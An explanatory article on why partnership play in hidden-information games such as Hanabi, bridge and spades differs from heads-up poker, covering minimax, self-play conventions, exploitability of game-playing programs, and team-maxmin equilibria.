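# Why partnership play differs from adversarial play in hidden-information games

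## What makes bridge, Hanabi and spades different from heads-up poker?

In a game of hidden information (game theorists say imperfect information), players act without seeing everything that affects the result. Most card games are like this, but chess and Go are not, because both players see the whole board. Heads-up poker, which is poker between two people, is the example researchers have studied most, and computer programs have beaten professionals at it since 2017. Bridge, Hanabi and partnership spades also hide cards, but in these games a player shares a score with someone else at the table and has to pass them information through bids, hints and played cards.

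The difference matters for writing programs that play well. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed the cooperative card game Hanabi as a test problem for AI research because the methods that had worked for chess, Go and two-player poker rely on a property that games with teammates lack. In Hanabi, they wrote, the value of a player's strategy "depends critically on the policies used by its teammates". In *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information*, Tian, Gong and Jiang (2020) listed poker among the games in which machines outplay human experts and described contract bridge as still unsolved.

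### The four games

In the usual form of heads-up poker, Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards are dealt face up in three stages. The players bet before the first stage and after each one. A player who faces a bet can fold and give up the pot, call (match the bet) or raise. If nobody folds, the better hand takes the pot. After looking at their own two cards, a player faces 1,225 possible opposing hands, and still 990 once all the shared cards are out. Whatever one player wins, the other loses. There is no partner to inform, so only the opponent draws conclusions from a bet.

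Hanabi players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand but their own. Two to five people play as a single team. The deck has fifty cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build a stack in each colour from 1 up to 5 and scores a point for every card in the stacks, so 25 is a perfect score. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint by naming a colour or a rank and pointing out every matching card in one teammate's hand. A hint uses up one of eight shared information tokens, and a discard or a finished stack restores one. The team loses one of its three lives for each wrong play, and the game ends when it loses the third. By the published rules the score is then zero, though many researchers count the cards played up to that point.

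Hanabi players learn about their own hands directly only through hints, which are scarce. Bard and colleagues calculated that a two-player team aiming for a perfect score can give at most 29 hints. The team starts with eight hint tokens and can earn up to four more from finished stacks and 17 from discards. Discards are limited because 25 of the fifty cards must go into the stacks, and the players still hold at least eight of the others when the deck runs out. The 25 cards in the stacks have 50 colours and ranks between them, so although a good hint covers several cards at once, the team cannot hint at every colour and rank individually.

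In bridge, four players form two partnerships, and each player gets thirteen cards. The game begins with an auction, in which players take turns either passing or making a higher bid. A bid names a number of tricks and a trump suit (or no trumps). A trick is a round in which each player lays down one card, and the highest card of the suit led wins unless somebody plays a trump. SUNY Oswego's *Bridge 101* explains that the auction ends after three players pass. The highest bid becomes the contract, and the player on the winning side who first named the contract's suit becomes the declarer.

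A bridge bid commits a side to take some number of tricks, but it has no other built-in meaning. Tian and colleagues contrast this with a Hanabi hint, which always discloses a fact about the cards. Under bridge's popular Stayman convention, for example, a player who answers partner's opening bid of one no-trump with two clubs is asking whether partner has four hearts or four spades, and need not hold any clubs. Such agreements are useful because each call can convey only limited information. There are about 635 billion possible thirteen-card hands, and the player who opens the auction has 36 possible calls (35 bids and a pass). If the hands were spread evenly over them, each call would stand for some 17.6 billion hands. Later bids narrow this down, but each one also raises the contract that the side may have to fulfil.

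In bridge, the opponent on declarer's left leads a card, and declarer's partner then lays their hand (the "dummy") face up on the table and makes no further decisions. Declarer plays both hands, controlling 26 cards against two defenders who cannot see each other's. Once the dummy is down, declarer and each defender see 26 cards, and the other 26 can be split between the two hidden hands in about 10.4 million ways, before anyone reasons from the bidding. But only declarer knows exactly what their own side holds. The defenders can inform each other only through the cards they play, which declarer also sees. What one side scores on a deal, the other loses. In team matches, two tables play the same deal, and the players convert the difference between the two results into International Match Points (IMPs).

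Partnership spades has the same seating and trick-taking as bridge, but spades are always trumps and the auction is much shorter. According to Pagat's *Spades*, a page on a website of card-game rules, each player bids once, naming a number of tricks from 0 to 13, and the partners' bids add up to their target. If North bids 1 and South bids 4, the pair needs five tricks. A pair that reaches its target scores ten points per trick bid and one point for each extra trick, while a pair that falls short loses ten points per trick bid. A side also loses 100 points when it accumulates ten extra tricks over several deals, which discourages cautious underbidding. A bid of zero, called nil, gains the side 100 points if the bidder takes no tricks and loses 100 otherwise. The nil bidder's partner still plays for their own number, but also tries to win tricks that the nil bidder would otherwise be forced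 to take.

Players in this standard form of spades may usually say only the number of tricks they bid. Some groups let partners discuss a joint bid under precise rules. A player may announce four sure tricks and perhaps six, but may not mention high hearts or a lone club, and the opponents hear the whole discussion. Partners can exchange information privately only after a blind nil, which is a nil bid made before the player looks at their cards. The bidder may then pass two cards face down to their partner and receive two in return.

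### Who shares a score, and who is watching

Game theorists classify games by their payoffs. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, all players get the same score. A two-team zero-sum game combines the two, since partners share a score and one team's gain is the other's loss.

| Game | Payoff | What a player cannot see | Who sees each action |
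|---|---|---|---|
| Heads-up poker | Two-player zero-sum | The opponent's two cards | The opponent |
| Hanabi | Common-payoff | Their own hand | Every teammate |
| Bridge | Two-team zero-sum | Three hands in the auction, two once the dummy is down | Partner and both opponents |
| Partnership spades | Two-team zero-sum | The other three hands | Partner and both opponents, except for cards passed after a blind nil |

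Spades is zero-sum over a whole game, since only one partnership wins the race to 500 points, but both can score in a single deal. If North and South bid five tricks and take five while East and West bid seven and take eight, the first pair earns 50 points and the second 71.

Almost every action in these games is public. A bridge player cannot communicate privately with a partner, just as a poker player cannot bet in secret. The games differ in whether the players watching are partners, opponents or both.

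### Strategy, equilibrium, self-play and convention

A strategy is a complete plan of what to do in every situation a player might face. Players can act only on what they know, so game theorists group the situations a player cannot tell apart into an information set. In poker, an information set contains one situation for each hand the opponent might hold, given the shared cards and the player's own. Tian and colleagues write σ(*I*, *a*) for the probability that the player takes action *a* at information set *I*, and the strategy σ is the full list of these probabilities. For example, a player who always raises with a pair of aces before the shared cards appear gives raising a probability of 1 in that situation.

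A line of play cannot be judged alone, because what an opponent or partner concludes from an action depends on which other hands would have led the player to take the same action. Bard and colleagues therefore describe a Hanabi strategy as a communication protocol, whose value depends on the whole scheme rather than on how the players signal in any one position.

A mixed strategy leaves some of the choice to chance. In a simplified last betting round of poker, the bettor holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability. The bet equals the pot, and the opponent can only call or fold. If the bettor always bets the good hand and bluffs at random with half of the bad ones, one bet in three is a bluff. An opponent who calls gains two pots a third of the time and loses one pot two-thirds of the time, for an average of zero, the same as folding. If the bettor never bluffed,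 the opponent would fold to every bet.

A Hanabi team gains nothing from this kind of randomness. If teammates pick at random among several joint plans, their expected score is an average of the plans' expected scores, and the best single plan does at least as well. For this reason, Tian and colleagues leave mixed strategies out of their search for better cooperative play.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no single player gains by changing alone. In the stripped-down poker hand, the equilibrium pairs that bluffing rate with an opponent who calls half the time, because a bluff then wins a pot as often as it loses one. An equilibrium can still be a poor way to play. Bard and colleagues give a Hanabi example in which no player hints on purpose and every player ignores the hints they receive. No player can improve the result alone, because the others would ignore a helpful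 hint and give no hints worth interpreting. An equilibrium strategy in heads-up poker guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, but one in Hanabi offers no comparable guarantee with a new partner.

In self-play, a program is trained or tested by playing with and against copies of itself. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, describe the cooperative form, in which a fixed group of programs trains and tests together; in their Hanabi experiments, a single program fills both seats. A poker program whose bets are easy to read loses chips once its copy learns to exploit the pattern, but a Hanabi program gains points when its copy can decode its hints. Training in Hanabi therefore strengthens whatever code the two copies happen to have found, however odd it would look to anyone else.

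Such a code is a convention, a shared rule that gives an action a meaning beyond its literal effect, where another rule could have served as well. Yu and colleagues mention agents that come to use the hint "blue" to mean "play your first card from the left". *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) cites a less surprising convention among human players, who discard unidentified cards from oldest to newest, which lets a partner predict which card will go next. Discarding from newest to oldest would also work if everyone did it. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) points out that different conventions may be incompatible.

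Researchers can measure how much experienced Hanabi players infer beyond the literal content of hints. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) replayed 425 two-player games from the public site hanab.live. For each of 9,017 human plays, they computed the chance that the card would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Players failed about 26 percentage points less often than these calculations predicted. The gap would probably be smaller for casual players, because the site's community publishes a system of conventions. Not all of the gap comes from conventions in the strict sense, since a partner who simply prefers to hint at playable cards also produces a positive gap, and that habit isn't really arbitrary.

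### What a player wants others to learn

In the stripped-down poker hand, concealment is worth a quarter of the pot to the bettor. With the strategies given above, the bettor wins three-quarters of the pot on average. If the opponent could see the bettor's cards, that would drop to half, because the opponent would fold against every good hand and call every bluff. The bettor can still reveal some information, as long as the opponent can't profit from it. A bet raises the probability of a good hand from one in two to two in three. A check in this toy version reveals that the hand is worthless, but the bettor loses nothing by this because the hand was going to lose anyway.

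In Hanabi, the other player is a partner rather than an opponent. A player may have to decide whether to play a card that has a one-half probability of being playable. The partner can see the card and can give either of two hints, each using one hint token, but neither hint's literal meaning settles whether the card is playable. If the partner's choice of hint is unrelated to the card, the player decides correctly half of the time. If the choice depends entirely on whether the card is playable, and the player knows how, the player always decides correctly, so concealment here halves the team's rate of correct decisions.

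A bridge defender has both a partner to inform and an opponent to hide information from. Playing a high or low card can show partner where the strength lies, but declarer sees the same card. Declarer has no partner left to inform and is free to mislead everyone at the table, much like a poker player. The laws of bridge forbid the defenders from agreeing on a secret code. The WBF's *Changes to the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge* (2023) revised the law on communication, among others, from January 2024. Spades bidders are in a similar position, since they choose from fourteen numbers and two opponents hear the bid.

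A poker player wants an action to reveal little, while a player in a partnership wants it to reveal a lot to their partner, who must already know how to interpret it. Poker programs learned to conceal information by playing against themselves. It is much less clear how a player, human or machine, can be sure of communicating with a partner whose way of interpreting actions they did not choose.

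## Why does equilibrium play protect you from an opponent but not from your partner?

An equilibrium strategy protects a heads-up poker player from their opponent, but it doesn't give a Hanabi player the same guarantee with a new partner. Although equilibrium means the same thing in both games, the other player's gain is your loss in poker and your gain too in Hanabi.

### The minimax theorem

In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved the theorem behind the poker player's guarantee. Take a two-player zero-sum game in which each side has a finite number of plans and may randomise among them. Call the players' strategies *x* and *y*, and let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the first player's average winnings, which the second player loses. Then

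max over *x* of [min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*)] = min over *y* of [max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*)] = *v*

Suppose one player in a two-player zero-sum game must announce a strategy, and the other then picks the most damaging reply. Announcing first is often a handicap for players who can't randomise, but von Neumann showed that the handicap disappears once players can mix their plans. With best play, the first player's expected payoff is then the same number *v* whichever player announces first, and *v* is called the value of the game.

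In matching pennies, each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and the first player wins a penny if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. If the first player announces "heads", the second shows tails and wins every time. Suppose instead that the first player announces a probability *p* of showing heads. Their average result is 2*p* − 1 against heads and 1 − 2*p* against tails. The second player can choose whichever is worse for the first, holding them to −|2*p* − 1|. The most the first player can guarantee is therefore zero, at *p* = ½. The second player can also hold the first to zero by tossing a fair coin, so the value of the game is zero. A player who tosses a fair coin breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who knows their strategy.

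In the simplified poker hand described earlier, the value is three-quarters of the pot. A bettor who bluffs at the equilibrium rate wins that much on average, however often the opponent calls. The two players' results add up to the pot rather than to zero, but the argument holds for any fixed total, so some authors write "constant-sum" where others write "zero-sum".

An equilibrium strategy protects you from an opponent because, in a zero-sum game, the opponent's best reply is also the worst thing that can happen to you. Suppose *x*₁ and *y*₁ form an equilibrium. The second player can't gain by leaving *y*₁, so the first player can't lose by it. The first player's payoff *u*(*x*₁, *y*) is therefore at least the equilibrium payoff *v* = *u*(*x*₁, *y*₁) for every *y*. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, call such equilibrium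 strategies "maxmin" strategies, meaning that no other strategy has a better worst case.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this protection:

exploitability(*x*) = *v* − min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*)

Flipping a fair coin in matching pennies has an exploitability of zero. A player who shows heads 60% of the time has an exploitability of 0.2 pennies a round, because an opponent who always shows tails wins 60% of the rounds and loses 40%. In the poker hand, a bettor who never bluffs has an exploitability of a quarter of the pot. A bettor who bluffs with every bad hand is equally exploitable, because the opponent can call every time.

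A zero-sum game can have many equilibria, and the players needn't agree on which one to use. Suppose that each player in matching pennies can hold the coin in either hand, and only the face of the coin counts. One player might always use the left hand and the other always the right. As long as the faces stay fifty-fifty, each habit is part of an equilibrium, and neither player loses anything because their habits differ. Game theorists call this property interchangeability. If (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂) are both equilibria, then a player using *x*₁ wins at least *v*, the value of the game, against any strategy, including *y*₂, and a player using *y*₂ loses at most *v* to any strategy, including *x*₁. The pair (*x*₁, *y*₂) therefore yields exactly *v*, and neither player can improve on it alone.

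### Two partners and two levers

Now suppose that the two players share a score. Equilibrium still requires that the second player can't gain by leaving *y*₁, but the second player's gain is now the first player's gain too. So *u*(*x*₁, *y*) ≤ *u*(*x*₁, *y*₁) for every other *y*, and the equilibrium score is now an upper bound instead of a lower one. No new partner can do better with you than the one you prepared with, and the equilibrium condition doesn't limit how much worse they might do.

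The smallest example, which MacQueen and Wright use, has two partners in separate rooms who each pull a left or right lever without communicating. Both score 1 if they pull the same lever and 0 if they don't. "Both pull left" and "both pull right" are equilibria with a perfect score. If one partner learned the left-hand equilibrium and the other learned the right-hand one, they score 0 every time, although each plays its own equilibrium without error.

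The lever game does have a strategy with a guarantee. A player who tosses a coin to choose the lever scores ½ on average whatever the partner does, while a player who always pulls left may score nothing. But the coin-tosser still averages only ½ with a partner who pulls left every time. In matching pennies, a player can expect no more than the guarantee against a competent opponent, whereas in the lever game, two coordinated partners get twice that. Two coin-tossers are also in equilibrium, since neither can raise the score alone, so the lever game has a third equilibrium, much worse than the two perfect ones.

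The guarantee shrinks as the number of options grows. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players score only if they choose the same one of ten levers. Strangers who choose at random average 0.1. In a second version, one lever is worth 0.9 instead of 1. Strangers who choose at random among the other nine match one time in nine and average about 0.11, but if both choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out, they score 0.9. Self-play never settles on that lever, because two copies training together can always agree on a better one. Self-play programs scored 1.0 with the partner they trained with and failed completely with partners from other training runs.

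Real levers usually have labels or positions, so two people facing levers numbered 1 to 10 might well both try number 1. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a repeated lever game in which the players, which are language-model programs, can't rely on shared numbers. Each player sees the levers under a private random numbering, so "number 1" is usually a different lever for each of them. Each player's numbering stays the same from round to round.

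### What self-play learns in each game

Self-play works in matching pennies because each copy corrects the other's mistakes. If the copy that wins by matching shows heads 60% of the time, the other copy earns more by showing tails, so it shows them more often, and then the first copy does better with tails too. Their strategies can keep cycling this way, so training algorithms need some way to stabilize them.

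In regret matching, a widely used method, each copy keeps a running total for every action of how much more that action would have earned than what the copy did. It then picks actions in proportion to their positive totals. Its play may vary from round to round, but in any two-player zero-sum game its average play approaches an equilibrium. It doesn't matter which one, because equilibria in these games are interchangeable.

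In the lever game, the copies amplify each other's leanings. Suppose random starting values make one copy pull left 51% of the time. Pulling left then earns the other copy 0.51 on average and pulling right earns it 0.49, so it starts pulling left more often. That gives the first copy more reason to pull left, and soon both pull left every time. Another training run might start at 49% and end with both copies always pulling right. Each run finishes with a perfect score, so a researcher couldn't tell from the scores that the two runs are incompatible. If half of all runs end on each lever, two programs from different runs score ½ on average, no better than tossing coins.

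Copies that train together can also come to depend on choosing the same action at the same time. MacQueen and Wright give a two-player game in which both players average 0.5 if they play action *a* together half of the time and action *b* together the other half. If each keeps the same fifty-fifty frequencies but chooses independently, they clash half of the time, and each averages −0.25. Copies can develop a joint pattern like this because they share a training history. A program that keeps only its own frequencies after training loses the pattern, although those frequencies would be enough to protect it from an opponent in a two-player constant-sum game.

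### Recent programs for two-player games

Programs trained by self-play have now mastered two-player games with far more hidden information than poker. In Stratego, a board wargame, each player secretly arranges forty pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, built a Stratego program called Ataraxos with less than $8,000 of computing. To keep copies of the program from cycling through counter-strategies as they played each other, the researchers penalised strategies for straying too far from random play. The penalty and the training updates both started large and shrank together during training.

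Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its twenty games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won more national titles and spent longer as world number one than any other player. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and a financial incentive to win. He also knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, so he had good reason to repeat anything that worked. This made the match a fair test of how well a fixed strategy holds up.

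In Generals.io, an online war game, players see only their own territory and the squares next to it. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program only against its current self and rewarded it only for winning. The program came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month run on the public one-against-one ladder, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Their simulator also supports two-against-two games, but they left learning in that format to future work.

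Sokota and colleagues applied the same techniques to Hanabi, where the two-player version of Ataraxos averaged 24.65 points out of 25 and got a perfect score in 77.5% of games. Ataraxos played both seats in those games, whereas in Stratego it faced a stranger who was trying to beat it. Its Hanabi score is therefore like the perfect score that two copies of a program get when they have to pick the same one of two levers. Hanabi programs from different training runs often score far worse together than with copies of themselves.

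### The limits of the guarantee

An equilibrium strategy doesn't win as much as possible against weak players. If an opponent in matching pennies always shows heads, flipping a fair coin only breaks even on average, while a player who noticed the habit could win every round. In the poker hand, a bettor could win the whole pot on average by bluffing with every bad hand against someone who always folds, or by never bluffing against someone who always calls. The equilibrium bettor wins three-quarters of the pot in both cases. However, each adjustment has an exploitability of a quarter of the pot, which the bettor risks losing if the opponent catches on.

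Playing an equilibrium strategy without adapting to opponents often gives up little in complicated games, because people make mistakes that hurt them against any sound strategy, such as folding a hand that can't lose. Ataraxos won 38 of its 40 games against visitors to the 2025 Stratego World Championship without adapting to any of them.

The guarantee also holds only as closely as a program approximates an equilibrium. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) showed that a program can beat top humans and still be far from one. Diplomacy is a board game about war in Europe, and "no-press" means that players can't talk to each other. The program, DORA, learned a two-player version, France against Austria, without any human games. On each turn, DORA uses regret matching to approximate an equilibrium among a small set of promising moves, then trains its neural networks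 on the result. It also looks for moves outside this set that would do well against its current strategy and adds them to the set.

Top players of this version could practise against DORA as much as they liked before the official games. DORA won 87% of those 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. Bakhtin and colleagues then froze DORA and trained a second program solely to beat it, and this program won 90.5% of its games. The game's value is 50%, so DORA fell at least 40 points short of it. Another opponent, trained by a simpler method, won 77% of its games against DORA. When DORA could search for extra moves during the game, the stronger opponent's win rate fell only to 85.8%.

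All these figures are lower bounds on exploitability, since a better exploiter might win more. Beating a fixed program is easier than building one that nobody can beat, because the exploiter doesn't have to balance its own play. The same gap may exist in other games. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that some superhuman Go programs beat others almost every time, without special training to exploit them.

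Tests against people can miss this kind of weakness. DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program from DeepMind, won 42 of 50 counted games on a public website in 2022. According to Sokota and colleagues, its opponents there were well below the top level and didn't know that they were playing a program or that its strategy never changed. At the 2023 world championship, where people knew what they were facing, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it. Niemeijer's twenty games are better evidence for Ataraxos, but a program trained to find flaws would search for them much more thoroughly than a person can in twenty games.

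A program can play worse if it prepares too closely for itself. When Ataraxos plans a move, it simulates both sides with its own trained network. This planning added about 120 points on the Elo rating scale that chess players use. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty that kept the plan close to the trained strategy, the rating fell by almost 500 points, to well below the program's rating without planning. The planner had started to rely on quirks of its own network that other opponents didn't share. A Hanabi program that learns its copy's private code makes a similar mistake, but in a zero-sum game researchers can correct the mistake by pulling the strategy back towards equilibrium.

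With three or more players, even an exact equilibrium does not guarantee protection. MacQueen and Wright show this with a three-player game called Offense-Defense. Player 0 can relax or defend, and Players 1 and 2 can each attack Player 0 or each other. A successful attack takes β from the victim. Player 0 loses nothing by defending, and attacks between Players 1 and 2 cancel out. In one equilibrium, Player 0 relaxes while the other two attack each other, and everyone gets zero. If only Player 1 switches to attacking Player 0, Player 1 gains β from Player 0 but loses β to Player 2, for no net gain. If both switch, each gains β and Player 0 loses 2β.

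Player 0 was playing an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game, and nobody cheated. But an equilibrium only rules out gains from one player changing strategy alone, and here two players changed at once. This can't happen to a heads-up poker player, who has only one opponent.

### How far a game is from one where self-play is safe

Self-play programs have beaten professionals at poker with more than two players, even though no theorem guarantees that their strategies are safe there. MacQueen and Wright asked what kind of structure in a game might explain this. They first defined a program's vulnerability as its score with the group it trained with minus its score with the worst possible replacements. Exploitability compares a strategy with the value of the game, but a game with several players may have no single value, so vulnerability uses the program's score with its training group instead.

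They then approximated the real game by a collection of separate two-player constant-sum games, one for each pair of players. Two numbers describe the quality of the approximation. The first, δ, is the largest error in any player's payoff. The second, γ, is the most that a player at equilibrium in the whole game could gain by changing strategy in one of the pairwise games, ignoring the rest. If *n* players learn by any of a broad family of regret-minimising methods, then

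vulnerability ≤ (*n* − 1)γ + 2δ

Offense-Defense is a sum of pairwise games, so δ is zero. Player 0 could gain β in the game against one attacker, so γ is β. The bound is therefore 2β, which equals Player 0's loss.

In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. In the two-lever game, they add up to 2 when the partners match and 0 when they don't. The closest constant-sum game has a total of 1 and gives each player half a point in every case, which differs from every real payoff by half a point. So δ is 0.5, γ is zero and the bound is 1, which is the whole score. A player who trained with a left-puller and then meets a right-puller loses that full point.

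MacQueen and Wright tested the measure on a three-player version of Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards and two rounds of betting. They trained 900 sets of strategies by self-play and divided them into thirty groups. On average, δ was 0.009, γ was 0.004, and the bound was about two and a half times the vulnerability they measured. They conjecture that multiplayer Texas hold'em is also close to a safe game, at least in the part that good players use, but the full game is too large to check. The Leduc result covers only opponents who learned in the same way, so players who set out to gang up on one person could still do more damage.

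MacQueen and Wright then ran the same test on Tiny Hanabi, a three-player game with two possible deals, *A* and *B*. Only Player 1 sees the deal, and then sends one of two signals. Everyone scores 1 if Players 2 and 3 both choose the action that fits the deal, and 0 otherwise. Either signal can stand for either deal, so the game has two equally good codes. They trained thirty groups from different random starting points. Some groups settled on one code and some on the other, and players from groups with different codes failed to coordinate.

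In Tiny Hanabi, the vulnerability was about 1, the largest possible. The approximation gave a δ of 0.5 and a γ of about zero, so the bound was also 1. As in the lever game, the closest collection of constant-sum games the algorithm found was a trivial one in which every outcome has a payoff of 0.5, so it is safe only because signals don't matter in it.

The measured vulnerability comes from the worst pairing, so strangers don't necessarily fail every time. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a high δ doesn't prove that self-play will fail in a particular game. Tiny Hanabi is one small case where the limit and the failure happened to coincide.

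### One method in two versions of Diplomacy

Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA on the full game of Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres and a player needs 18 to win. The game is zero-sum overall, but any two players can gain together at the others' expense. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) gives an example. France orders an army from Paris to Burgundy, and Germany orders one there from Munich. The armies are equal, so neither gets in. If France also orders its army in Marseille to support the move, it has two units against one and succeeds, unless another country supports Germany.

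A support order works only if it matches the supported move exactly. If Italy supports a German move to Burgundy while Germany goes somewhere else, the support is wasted. All players write their orders at the same time, and in no-press Diplomacy they can't agree on them beforehand. So two allies face a lever game on almost every turn, with many more than two levers.

To test DORA, Bakhtin and colleagues had one program play against six copies of another. The seven players' scores add up to 100%, so a program that plays as well as the others should score about 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games. The "human-started" program used the same basic method as DORA but began with networks trained on human games.

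| One player | Among six copies of | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | A second DORA training run | 7.5% |
| The second DORA run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started program | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started program | 2.2% |

The two DORA runs are the most informative comparison because they differed only in their random starting values. If one had simply been the better player, it should have scored more than 14.3% among copies of the other, but both scored far less. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that the runs had probably reached different equilibria, each with its own habits of support, so a lone player from one run couldn't fit in among copies of the other. They were right to be cautious, because an idealised form of their method provably converges to an equilibrium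 in two-player zero-sum games, but no such proof exists for seven players, and the runs might not have reached an equilibrium at all.

In the two-player game, only a program trained specifically against DORA beat it reliably. In the seven-player game, DORA did badly when playing with programs that had never encountered it, including one that differed from it only by chance.

The human-started program did much better among SearchBots, partly because the researchers kept it close to human play. During its training games, it could choose only among moves proposed by the network that had learned from people, and they never updated that network. This made the program far stronger than SearchBot when playing among SearchBots, but it didn't help among six DORAs, which had learned nothing from people.

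## Can a team be treated as a single player?

The lever players and the Diplomacy programs failed with partners they had never prepared with. Regular bridge partners can spend years agreeing on their methods, and they share a score, so we might treat each pair as a single player. Bridge would then be a two-player zero-sum game, and the minimax theorem would give each side a strategy with a guaranteed result.

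A team could be treated as a single player if partners could tell each other everything as they played. Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, point out that a team with enough communication gets exactly what a single player would get in its place. Bridge defenders can't communicate this freely. One person playing both defenders' hands under the rules could look at East's hand and choose a card, but before turning to West's hand she would have to forget everything about East's except the cards already played. On East's next turn she would have to remember East's hand and forget West's.

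A player with perfect recall remembers everything they have learned, including their own earlier choices. Each bridge defender has perfect recall, but the two treated as one player have imperfect recall. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) describes team games in general as two-player zero-sum games with imperfect recall. A team can therefore be treated as a single player, but the guarantees that protect a poker player depend on perfect recall, which the team lacks.

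### A game with two letters

In the smallest example, two partners and an adversary each choose A or B at the same time. The team scores 1 if the partners match and the adversary picks the other letter, and 0 otherwise. The adversary loses as many points as the team scores. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017) presents the same game with the adversary's choices labelled differently.

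Suppose first that the partners randomise independently. One picks A with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*. If the adversary picks B, the team scores when both partners pick A, with probability *pq*. If the adversary picks A, the team scores with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The team can guarantee only the smaller of these probabilities. If both partners toss fair coins, each is ¼.

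Independent partners can't guarantee more than ¼. The square root of a product is never larger than the average of the two factors, so √(*pq*) is at most (*p* + *q*)/2 and √((1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)) is at most 1 − (*p* + *q*)/2. The two square roots add up to at most 1, so they can't both exceed ½. Therefore *pq* and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) can't both exceed ¼.

Now suppose the partners secretly toss one coin together before the game, and both play A on heads and B on tails. They always match, and their letter differs from the adversary's half of the time, whatever the adversary picks. This guarantees the team ½. No plan guarantees more, because an adversary who also tosses a coin will pick the partners' letter half of the time.

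Finally, suppose the adversary has to commit first and announces a probability *r* of picking A. The partners score *r* if they both play B and 1 − *r* if they both play A. They can agree, without a coin, to play whichever scores higher, which gives them at least ½. The adversary's best choice is *r* = ½, which holds the team to ½.

For independent partners, then, the order of commitment matters:

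max over *x*₁, *x*₂ of [min over *y* of *u*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *y*)] = ¼

min over *y* of [max over *x*₁, *x*₂ of *u*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *y*)] = ½

In a two-player zero-sum game the two numbers would be equal. Von Neumann's proof requires every mixture of two strategies to be a strategy too, which isn't true for partners who randomize independently. They can both play A or both play B, but they can't mix the two equally, because if each partner plays A half of the time, one will sometimes play A while the other plays B.

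The forgetful player has the same problem. She picks a letter for her first body, forgets it, and picks one for her second. She guarantees ¼ if she tosses a coin at each choice, but ½ if she settles both choices with one toss at the start. A player with perfect recall can do equally well by randomising move by move or by drawing a complete plan in advance, as the mathematician Harold Kuhn proved in 1953, but this equivalence does not hold for teams.

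The gap can be wider when both sides are teams. Schulman and Vazirani (2017) measured how much a team of *k* players can gain by committing after the other team instead of before it. With two actions per player and payoffs from −1 to 1, the gain can reach 2(1 − 2^(1−*k*)), which is 1 for two pairs, or half the range. They also found that a team whose players act independently against opponents who randomise jointly can lose up to 1 − 2^(1−*k*), which is ½ for a pair. The letter game reaches this limit, since on the same scale independent partners guarantee −½ and partners with a coin guarantee 0.

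### The best that independent partners can do

Von Stengel and Koller named the independent team's best guarantee in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997). In a team-maxmin equilibrium, the partners choose their separate probabilities to make their worst result against any adversary as good as possible. In the letter game, each partner flips a fair coin, which guarantees the team ¼.

Every team-maxmin equilibrium of a game gives the team the same value, and no Nash equilibrium is better for the team, though some are much worse. For example, all three players picking A is a Nash equilibrium in which the team scores 0. Neither partner can improve the result alone, because switching to B would only break the match, and the adversary has no reason to switch.

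The team-maxmin guarantee also depends on both partners playing their team-maxmin strategies. If one chooses by tossing a fair coin and the other always plays A, an adversary who also plays A keeps the team's payoff at zero.

### What independence can cost

Basilico and colleagues worked out how much a team can lose when its members cannot randomise jointly. They considered games with no negative payoffs, *n* players, counting the adversary, and *m* actions for each player. The highest payoff a team can guarantee by randomising jointly is at most *m*^(*n*−2) times the highest it can guarantee otherwise, and some games reach this limit.

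A larger letter game reaches the limit. Each of the *n* players, including the adversary, names one of *m* letters, and the team scores 1 only if all the letters match. Partners who choose one random letter together guarantee an expected score of 1/*m*, while partners who choose independently guarantee 1/*m*^(*n*−1). With two partners and ten letters, the guarantees are 1/10 and 1/100. Adding a third partner leaves the joint guarantee at 1/10 but cuts the independent one to 1/1,000.

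Basilico and colleagues show that the loss is never greater by turning any joint plan into an independent one. With two partners, the first plays each action as often as the joint plan does, and the second chooses with equal probability among the actions the plan gives them. Every pair of actions in the joint plan then comes up at least 1/*m* as often as before, and since no payoff is negative, the other pairs can't lower the team's expected payoff.

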